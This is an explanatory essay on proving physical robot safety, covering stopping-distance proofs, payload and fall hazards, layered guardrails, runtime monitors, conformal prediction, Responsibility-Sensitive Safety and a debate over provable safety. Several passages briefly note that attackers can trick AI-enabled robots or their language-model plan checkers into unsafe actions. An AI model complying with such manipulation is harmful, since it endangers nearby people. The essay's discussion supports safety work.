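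Each point of contact can stick, slide or separate, and the equations of motion differ in each case. Ten points have 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations, and the combination can change at any moment. Soft objects add variables. A rough model of a blanket might use 100 points, each with a position and a velocity in three dimensions, which makes 600 variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid would need 10^1200 points, compared with 10^28 for the seven-joint arm.

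Simulators also differ in how they model contact. According to NVIDIA, Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, runs the same controller in a second simulator because differences in contact physics expose unusual cases. This is a good way to find faults, but a proof requires a model whose error has a known limit.

Standards for grasping therefore tend to require minimum success rates. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily report on China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, lists minimums for one-armed grasping of 90% for rigid objects and 85% for fragile or easily deformed ones. The standards take effect on 1 April 2027. A robot that only just met them could fail to grasp 15 of every 100 fragile objects.

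### The same path with a sponge or a pan of hot oil

A safety check based only on the arm's path gives the same result whether the gripper holds a sponge, a knife or a pan of hot oil. Suppose the arm carries half a kilogram of oil at 180 °C past a nurse at 0.25 m/s. The oil's kinetic energy is about 0.016 J, far below most of the contact limits in SARA shield. If the oil spilled and cooled to skin temperature, it would release roughly 145,000 J of heat. Halving the arm's speed would cut the kinetic energy by three-quarters but would not reduce this heat.

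Engineers can solve the geometric part of the problem. A 20 cm knife makes the arm 20 cm longer, so the program has to include the blade in the space the arm sweeps through. SARA shield also has stricter energy limits for sharp edges. For both corrections, the system needs data on whether the arm is holding a knife and which way the blade points.

The danger of a liquid also depends on where it lands. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path are the same whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand, so a rule that banned the movement would also prevent the robot from making tea.

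The load can make even the safe fallback harmful. If the hospital cart carries a 30 cm wide bowl of hot soup and brakes at 1 m/s², the surface of the soup tilts by about 6 degrees and rises 1.5 cm at the front rim. Sloshing can raise it further. The soup may then spill onto someone even if the cart stops before it reaches anybody, as the proof guarantees.

### A glass near the edge of a table

Suppose the arm sets down a glass 1 cm from the edge of a table. The glass is stable, the arm has kept its distance from everyone, and nothing is moving. The danger comes from what people usually do at tables, such as reaching across them in loose sleeves.

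*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a matter of *decision safety*, which means that an action suits its context. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove. The paper distinguishes decision safety from *action safety*, which covers physical limits such as collisions and forces, and from *human-centred safety*, which concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. A forum post, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, uses the first two categories and describes action safety as well handled by existing methods. That is fair for the hospital cart but somewhat optimistic for an arm that handles paper cups.

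Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can cover all three kinds of safety. If a robot relies on safety training alone, nothing blocks an unsafe command when the training fails. A filter on movements can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. A language model that checks plans might flag that danger, but it can hallucinate, attackers can manipulate it, and it is too slow to prevent a collision.

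One proposal is to put separate guardrails outside the model that controls the robot. One layer monitors perception, planning and control and estimates the risk in each. The other intervenes through a decision gate, which rejects unsuitable plans and triggers replanning, and an action gate, which changes or blocks physically unsafe commands. Engineers could then verify and update each part separately.

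This design is supported by an argument rather than a theorem. The proofs described in earlier sections apply to the action gate because collisions and joint limits have formulas, but the decision gate has no comparable formula for a badly placed glass. The action gate also provides no backup against this kind of danger. If the decision gate misses 5% of badly placed glasses, the action gate will let all of those through, since placing a glass badly breaks no physical limit.

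Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues similarly argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026) that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, so the robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, Robey says that current work on aligning AI systems with human values falls far short of making robots safe. Whether a robot can safely pour water depends on where the mug is, so it can't refuse every such request the way a chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

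Some of the same researchers have tried to derive the rules from context. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that works out safety rules while the robot operates, connects them to its surroundings and enforces them. A robot may need to behave differently in the same hallway when it is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency. Once such a system has turned a rule into a forbidden region, a filter can enforce the region with mathematical rigour. But a proof about the filter takes the rule as given. If the system overlooks a wet-floor sign, the filter will enforce a forbidden region that doesn't include the wet floor.

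### When stopping makes things worse

Most of the proofs so far depend on the robot being able to stop safely at any time. But an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, and an arm that stops halfway through pouring from a kettle leaves the kettle tilted. At 50 ml per second, half a litre of boiling water would run out in ten seconds while the arm stood still.

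A proof about motion can also leave out the danger from loads held overhead. Suppose an arm is holding a 5 kg box still, half a metre above someone's head, when its power fails. The arm has no kinetic energy at that point. Brakes can lock the joints, but if the gripper needs power to stay closed, the box falls and lands with about 25 J. SARA shield's limit for blunt contact with the face is 0.11 J.

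In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that factories define approved exit states for a robot that loses permission to continue an action. To test them, engineers would withdraw permission at random moments and compare the robot's response with the approved one. A robot pouring from the kettle would turn it upright and then stop. This is still a safe fallback in the formal sense, but the robot has to move to reach it, so the checker must also prove that the exit movement is safe from every stage of the pour.

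### Humanoids that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) present the findings of a study group of the engineers' association IEEE. They say engineers must generally assume a humanoid is unstable even with every joint braked and the power off, the usual safe state for a fixed arm.

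A survey of more than 160 humanoid models found an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. If the centre of mass of a 66 kg robot drops by 80 cm in a fall, it releases about 520 J, more than 300 times SARA shield's limit for a blunt contact with the chest. A speed limit does little to reduce this energy, because it comes from the drop in height. The new Chinese standards advise a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, according to 北京日报, and at that speed the same robot has only about 8 J of kinetic energy.

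Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a protective region around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed. If somebody approaches the region, the robot would plant both feet and stay almost still, posed so that it would fall away from the person. People also move while a robot falls, so if a fall takes about a second, someone walking at 1.6 m/s could start 3.2 m from an average robot and still end up underneath it.

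The report concludes that designers can reduce the risk of falls but can't eliminate it. It also says that the usual measure of reliability, the rate of dangerous failures per hour, is poorly suited to balance, because a humanoid can fall with every component working if somebody bumps into it. Tests on a set of standard tasks would help, but nobody can test every task a general-purpose robot might do.

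Agility's latest humanoid, Digit 5, uses a different fallback. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, September 2026) reports that it can stop or sit down when people are near, whereas earlier models had to work behind barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. Agility's technology chief says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

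Kneeling is a sensible resting state because a low robot doesn't fall as far. But the robot needs power, working joints and enough time to kneel. An earlier safety feature on Digit has a similar limitation. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a "Category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. This prevents a fall when someone presses the stop button too early in a step, but not when the battery dies. A proof would have to show that the robot always starts to kneel while it still has enough energy and time to finish.

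The main international safety standard for such robots is still a draft. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, including legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots. ISO (2025) described it as a working draft in June 2025. The Serbian standards institute's listing, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (ISS, 2026), shows a corresponding European project in January 2026. ISO now lists the standard at stage 30.20, in which its committee reviews a draft, and it must pass further votes before publication. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies install and use the robots.

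Even when finished, the standard will leave out several of the dangers in this section. The committee draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid on a hospital ward. It also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids.

Existing standards don't fill the gap. Prather and Keller found only one safety standard, the American R15.08-1, that doesn't exclude actively balanced robots, and it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports the publication of the first international standard for legged robots. Its tests measure performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles but don't set safety requirements. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards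 lag behind the technology.

### Checking the commands of a learned model

Some robot software lacks even basic limits on movement. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, found that the script for running OpenVLA on a robot sends the model's output to the motors without checking its range. The software for π0, another vision-language-action model, also streams commands without validating them. A robot's motor controllers may have their own limits, but the software doesn't ensure that they do.

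Gupta built a monitor called SafeContract, which limits each joint's position and speed and records every violation. The limits come from demonstrations of the task, with the speed limit set at the 99th percentile of the changes between successive commands. Gupta tested it in simulation on three learned controllers: Diffusion Policy, which produces commands by gradually removing noise from random ones; VQ-BeT, which builds them from a learned vocabulary of movements; and ACT, which plans several steps at a time.

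Two of the controllers had to push a block onto a target, and each did 200 runs with the monitor and 200 without it. The third, ACT, had to pass a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total, and did 50 runs with the monitor and 50 without it. That makes 900 runs. The paper's total of 450 counts only one of the two conditions.

Gupta also asked which measurements distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The lower half of the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher on a measurement than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 means the measurement is no better than chance at telling the two apart. The reversal rate is how often a joint's command changes sign.

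| | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without → with monitor | 58% → 57% | 56.5% → 54.5% | 62% → 56% |
| Speed violations caught | 772 | 1,847 | 4,758 |
| *Predicts failure:* speed violations | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| *Predicts failure:* jerk | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| *Predicts failure:* reversal rate | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Only the reversal rate predicted failure well for all three controllers. Frequent reversals suggest that a robot is dithering instead of making progress. Speed violations predicted almost nothing for ACT, which mostly failed by making ordinary-looking movements that didn't accomplish the task.

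Speed limits are still useful. In the cart's proof, the limit ensures that the stopping distance is correct, though it isn't meant to show whether the cart is going to the right ward. "Failure" in the study also means an unfinished task, which may be harmless, and a successful run can end with a glass at the edge of a table. Gupta calculated each measurement over a whole run, so the results don't show whether a monitor could raise the alarm in time.

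Gupta found no statistically significant loss of performance with the monitor, but the tests could have missed one. For ACT, the results are compatible with a drop in success of up to about 25 percentage points. SafeContract limits each joint separately, so it can also change an arm's path. This is why the flat arm hit the bed rail when only its elbow was slowed.

Gupta describes SafeContract as a monitoring tool, not a safety guarantee, and notes that no check on commands alone can detect a valid movement towards the wrong target. The study tested three controllers, none of them built on a language model, and didn't test OpenVLA or π0.

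### Turning each danger into a rule

Engineers can answer many of these objections by turning the danger into a limit on something the robot can measure. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the company STATE16, lists payload limits, restricted zones and site rules alongside collision limits. The robot may carry out an action only if the action passes every check. Otherwise the system changes or blocks the action, switches to a fallback or asks a person.

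For the hospital arm, such rules could include:

- Lift nothing heavier than 2 kg, as measured at the wrist.
- Use only tools from a rack with electronic tags, which contains no knives.
- Raise no load above 1.2 m while anyone is within 2 m.
- Release an object only if its base is at least 10 cm from the edge of the table.

These rules work like the cart's. If the cameras can misjudge the distance to the edge by up to 1 cm, the program requires a reading of at least 11 cm before the arm releases anything. A proof can then show that the arm never releases an object less than 10 cm from the edge.

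As Or notes, a filter can enforce a rule only if the action, the state and the limit are in a form it can evaluate. Weight and distance are easy to put in that form, but "sharp", "hot" and "fragile" need suitable sensors or a network that recognises objects. FEARL's laser scanner could detect none of these properties. If a camera system recognised 99% of knives and the arm came across ten a day, the system would miss one about every ten days. The robot would therefore follow even an exact rule against knives only as reliably as it recognised them.

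The list of rules also has no clear end when the robot may handle anything. The 10 cm rule doesn't prevent the arm from putting a glass on a folded newspaper, behind a door or next to a sleeping patient's elbow. Engineers can add a rule for each, but a home with 1,000 kinds of object has 499,500 pairs that might be dangerous together and about 166 million groups of three. Rules also block harmless actions. The arm could never put a glass on a shelf 15 cm deep, because no point on it is at least 10 cm from both the front and the back. Kim and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify or test every case in advance when tasks and surroundings are open-ended.

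A list of permitted jobs, unlike a list of dangers, can be complete. Suppose the hospital arm may move only three kinds of sealed medicine cup, from two racks to four trays. That gives 24 jobs, few enough for engineers and nurses to examine each one. They might notice that the arm could move a cup perfectly but give it to the wrong patient, and require the code on the cup to match the patient's wristband. The arm would reject any other request, including one to pass someone a blanket.

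## What happens when a proof's assumptions are false, and what other evidence is there?

A proof's guarantee does not apply when one of its assumptions is false. The hospital cart may drive at 1.0 m/s when the nearest person is more than 2.62 m away, because its engineers assumed that people move at 1.6 m/s at most. If a visitor runs at 3 m/s, the same formula gives a minimum distance of 4.30 m. A wet floor that halves the braking power also increases this distance, even if everybody walks. The table shows the distances in metres for all three tiers.

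| Tier | As assumed | Person runs at 3 m/s | Braking halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 0.3 m/s | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 2.55 |
| Medium, 1.0 m/s | 2.62 | 4.30 | 4.72 | 7.80 |
| Fast, 2.0 m/s | 5.92 | 9.00 | 11.12 | 17.00 |

The combined effect of two false assumptions can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the medium tier, the runner adds 1.68 m and the wet floor adds 2.10 m, but together they add 5.18 m because the runner keeps approaching while the robot takes longer to stop.

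Suppose the cart passes the original medium test with a gap of 2.70 m, and the person runs straight at it. The cart brakes at its next decision, 0.2 seconds later, and is still moving at about 0.5 m/s when they collide. If the person walks but the floor is wet, the speed at contact is about the same. In both cases the cart loses roughly three-quarters of its kinetic energy before contact, so the rule still makes the collision milder, but the cart is no longer passively safe.

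Engineers could assume that everybody runs, but the cart would then spend much more time in the slow tier. They could also choose a limit that most people stay below, but as Mitsch and colleagues point out, this turns the guarantee into a probability of safety. If walking speeds in the corridor follow a normal distribution with an average of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, about 2.3% of people exceed 1.6 m/s. With 200 passers-by a day, that is four or five people.

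### Other common weak points

- **Sensors.** The cart's margin covers a distance reading that is wrong by a few centimetres. It doesn't cover a person whom the scanner misses altogether.
- **Delay.** If a busy computer takes 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.2, the medium tier needs 3.40 m.
- **Payload.** A 50 kg load on a 100 kg cart cuts the deceleration by a third if the brakes can't supply more force. The medium tier then needs 3.67 m.
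- **Software outside the proof.** If the scanner freezes and its driver program keeps repeating the last reading, the person appears to stand still.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) put a shield around a learned controller and explicitly claim no guarantee for unmodelled payloads, sensor blind spots or non-rigid obstacles. Their system also has a learned predictor that ranks the actions the shield permits. The predictor missed 14% of collisions in simulation, so it couldn't replace the shield if the shield's assumptions failed.

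### Monitors that compare the model with the motion

A runtime monitor can detect some false assumptions while the robot is moving. Mitsch and colleagues use ModelPlex to generate monitors that compare two successive sets of measurements and test whether the verified model allows the change between them. If it does, the proof covers what the robot has just done. Otherwise the robot starts a fail-safe action, such as braking.

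The model would be too slow to run on the robot because it contains equations of motion and open choices. KeYmaera X therefore reduces it to plain arithmetic in advance, so the robot only has to insert its measurements. Two of the resulting conditions are that no obstacle moves faster than *V* and that the robot accelerates only when it has passed the distance test.

Suppose the cart is driving at 1.0 m/s and someone starts running towards it at 3 m/s from 4.40 m away. At the next reading, 0.2 seconds later, the gap has shrunk by 0.80 m to 3.60 m, although the model allows it to shrink by at most 0.52 m. A cart with a monitor brakes immediately and stops with the runner 10 cm away. Without a monitor, the cart keeps driving at 3.60 m and 2.80 m because both gaps pass the ordinary test. It brakes at 2.00 m and hits the runner at about 0.46 m/s.

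The monitor helps here because the runner breaks the assumption while there is still room to stop. A wet floor doesn't affect the readings until the cart brakes. The cart's speed should fall from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s in the first 0.2 seconds of braking, so a reading of 0.9 m/s reveals the problem, but by then the brakes are already fully on. A brief brake test at the start of each corridor would reveal it sooner. No such test helps with a person the scanner can't detect, because the monitor uses the same scanner.

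### Widening the model until it contains the measurements

Engineers can also look for false assumptions before the robot starts work. In conformance testing, they give the real robot and its model the same commands and check that every measurement lies inside the model's reachable set. *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, 2024) introduces a program that repairs a failed model by widening its uncertainty until the reachable set contains all the measurements, while keeping the set as small as possible.

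For example, the hospital's engineers might brake the cart 25 times and measure decelerations between 0.92 and 1.08 m/s². A model that assumes exactly 1 m/s² fails the test. The widened model uses 0.92 m/s² as the weakest braking, which raises the medium tier's distance from 2.62 m to 2.80 m. If the cart later brakes at only 0.88 m/s², the engineers widen the model again, and the distance rises to 2.91 m.

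Widening a model's uncertainty can make it too cautious to be useful, and a more detailed model may then work better. Liu compared three models of a six-joint arm. The simplest left out communication delays, so the program had to treat their effects as random disturbances. The uncertainty was 8 to 15 times smaller, depending on the joint, when the model allowed one time step for each command to reach the arm and one for each measurement to come back.

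Realistic models can also let a robot finish its task faster. Liu checked a model of walking people against video recordings of pedestrians and used it to steer a mobile robot through dense crowds. The robot reached its goal 1.4 to 3.5 times as fast as with methods based on the safety standard for personal care robots, and there were no collisions while the robot was moving.

Liu stresses that passing these tests doesn't formally prove that the model contains everything the robot can do. If all 25 stops were on a dry floor, the model doesn't cover a wet one. Liu therefore proposes continuing the same comparison while the robot operates, and triggering a fail-safe action when a measurement falls outside the reachable set.

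### How much a clean record proves

Engineers can also run the whole robot and count its failures, which tests all the assumptions together. If a robot fails in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 runs without a failure, a robot could still fail once in 100 runs. The real FEARL robot had 18 runs without a failure, for which the exact formula gives the limit of about 15% mentioned earlier.

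Confirming a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of runs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours. They argue that society would expect self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer, or one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. A car with exactly this rate has about a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, so even 30 billion miles wouldn't be enough. By the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence takes 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

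The evidence also applies only to the software that produced it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing a single line of the planning program could introduce a new fault, so the evidence would have to be collected again. Simulation is faster, but a simulator that correctly predicts one driving program's accident rate may mispredict another's, because the second program might confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't model.

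"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars" uses proof for the car's decisions and statistics mainly for its sensors. Its method needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, because at least two independent systems have to detect every object. If a system has no failures in that time, its failure rate is estimated to be at most about 3 in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Heavy snow that blinds both at once would break this assumption, and the calculation would then greatly overstate the car's safety.

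### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around the output of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Suppose the hospital cart predicts where each person will be one second later. Its engineers measure the errors of 99 predictions and sort them from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.6 m, the next prediction has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.6 m of the person's actual position.

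This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the predictor doesn't have to be good, although a bad one gets a wide margin.

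The same reasoning applies to the braking tests. After 25 stops, the next one has a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of being the weakest so far. This is true only if the next stop is like the others, so the figure doesn't apply to the first stop on a wet floor.

With a 95% margin and five predictions a second, the cart's prediction error would still exceed the margin about 15 times a minute on average. The 95% is also an average over everyone the cart meets. If one person in ten is a child, the margin could hold for 99% of predictions about adults but only 60% of those about children. And if the new margin changes how the cart drives, people may walk around it differently, so the old recordings may no longer be representative.

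### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Different parts of a robot need different kinds of evidence, which then have to be combined. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose giving each part a probabilistic contract, which specifies that if the part's assumptions hold, its output meets a stated condition with at least a certain probability.

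Their example is a care robot that a language model sends to three rooms to check on residents and bring water. One layer checks that the plan matches the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. Another checks whether the robot is approved to work in its surroundings, and it blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The last layer controls movement and force. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

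If each of three layers works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time, because the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their failure rates. This holds whether or not the failures are related. Related failures improve the total here, since three layers that always fail together fail only 1% of the time. But they make backup sensors less useful, because a backup helps only if it works when the other sensor fails.

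The 99% figure is hard to establish. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ordinary statistical limits don't apply to a language model's actions, because each step depends on the ones before it. Engineers also have to measure the rates again whenever they replace the model, and the rates can become outdated as the surroundings change. Versions of conformal prediction exist for data that aren't exchangeable, but nobody has yet extended them to layered systems like this. The proposal is therefore a plan for combining evidence that engineers still have to collect.

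### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows how a proof can state its assumptions about other people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. They considered it impossible to guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car with others on every side can't stop them from driving into it. They aimed instead for a car that never causes an accident, and based the rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care. Mobileye presents them as five principles:

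1. Keep a safe distance from the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on having the right of way.
4. Be careful where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The safe distance behind another car is similar to the hospital cart's. The rear car drives at *v*ᵣ and may speed up at *a* during its reaction time ρ, after which it brakes at *b*min or harder. The front car drives at *v*f and brakes at *b*max at most. The required distance is

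*v*ᵣρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*min) − *v*f²/(2*b*max),

or zero if the result is negative. When the gap is too small, the rear car has to brake at *b*min or harder. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved with KeYmaera X that two cars in the same lane never collide if they follow this rule. They then turned the verified model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and used monitors to check the code's behaviour in simulation. This closes part of the gap between a proof and the program that runs.

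Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 78 m, after subtracting the 39 m the front car travels while braking. If the front car instead hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the rear car needs a gap of 117 m. With only 78 m, it would in the worst case hit the front car at almost 18 m/s. The theorem remains true, because it only covers front cars that brake no harder than *b*max.

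### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed, among other things, that drones should fly only with a proof of safety. In a 2024 public debate among researchers about whether proofs can make physical systems safe, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can prove that the symbols match the world. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and that nobody could fully measure the starting state of a complicated situation. In his view, the most anyone can get is a guarantee about a rough approximation for a short time.

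Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they didn't prove that it would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson also notes that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design, so someone still has to inspect it.

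Omohundro replied that engineers already build millions of bridges using rules, equations and tables of material properties, and know where these apply. A computer could check that a new design follows the rules. The proofs don't have to cover every possible machine, because engineers can design machines that are easy to verify. Omohundro also argued that physicists know the basic laws for everything that happens at everyday energies.

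Others pointed out that those laws don't help much with ordinary engineering problems. Engineers measure a tyre's grip on a wet floor rather than calculating it from particle physics. Omohundro agreed that engineers' models depend on experiments as well as theory. He also accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and that the aim is to limit the probability of failures and the damage they do.

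Omohundro worried mainly about attackers with powerful AI, and test statistics are weak evidence of safety against them. A record without failures is informative only if future use resembles the tests, and an attacker looks for cases that nobody tested. But an attacker can also look for false assumptions in a proof. One critic said that a person who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that followed all of today's rules.

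Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs take much less work, and cited experts who thought it would match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. AI has now done so, which makes proving easier, but the hospital still has to find out how slippery its floor is.

David Manheim made a narrower claim about self-driving cars. In his design, a verified operating system would run the software, engineers would measure how often the sensors fail, and a simple verified program would stop an unverified AI driver from breaking the RSS rules. He originally wrote that, if everyone followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road might be slippery, the car might misread its layout, or a pedestrian might behave in a way the rules don't cover.

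Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and listed exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which Manheim added to the title. "Modulo" here means "apart from". Dietterich thinks nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a robot can't know how uncertain it should be about things it has never met. But researchers could measure their progress by how many assumptions they remove.

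### Which points are about facts and which about words

Much of this dispute is about what "safe" and "guarantee" mean. Dickson and Manheim both accept that a proof about a car depends on a model of the car, but they disagree about whether "provably safe" fairly describes the result. Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean a limit on a probability rather than a strict proof. A hospital can settle such questions by writing down the assumptions and the probability, whatever it calls the result.

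The change from "have" to "cause" also turned a prediction about how many people would be hurt into a claim that is partly a rule for assigning responsibility. A pedestrian who runs into the road can be hurt just as badly by a car that is not to blame. The rule for assigning responsibility depends on what people accept. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise say that regulators should help choose values such as the reaction time.

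Other points are factual questions that measurements can settle, such as how often visitors run in the corridor, how far the cart slides on a wet floor, and whether two sensors tend to fail in the same weather.

Dickson doubts that a limit on the probability of failure is much use unless it makes safety nearly certain. That is reasonable for a machine that might produce a deadly virus, because one failure could be catastrophic. But for a hospital cart, proof of at most one collision in a million hours would be valuable, provided the hospital could trust the figure.

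One critic of Manheim's plan predicted that the verified program would either restrict the car so much that it couldn't drive well, or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that most of the rules only limit speed and distance, which a simple program can check. Engineers can test the critic's prediction by building such a car and counting its collisions and the journeys it fails to finish.
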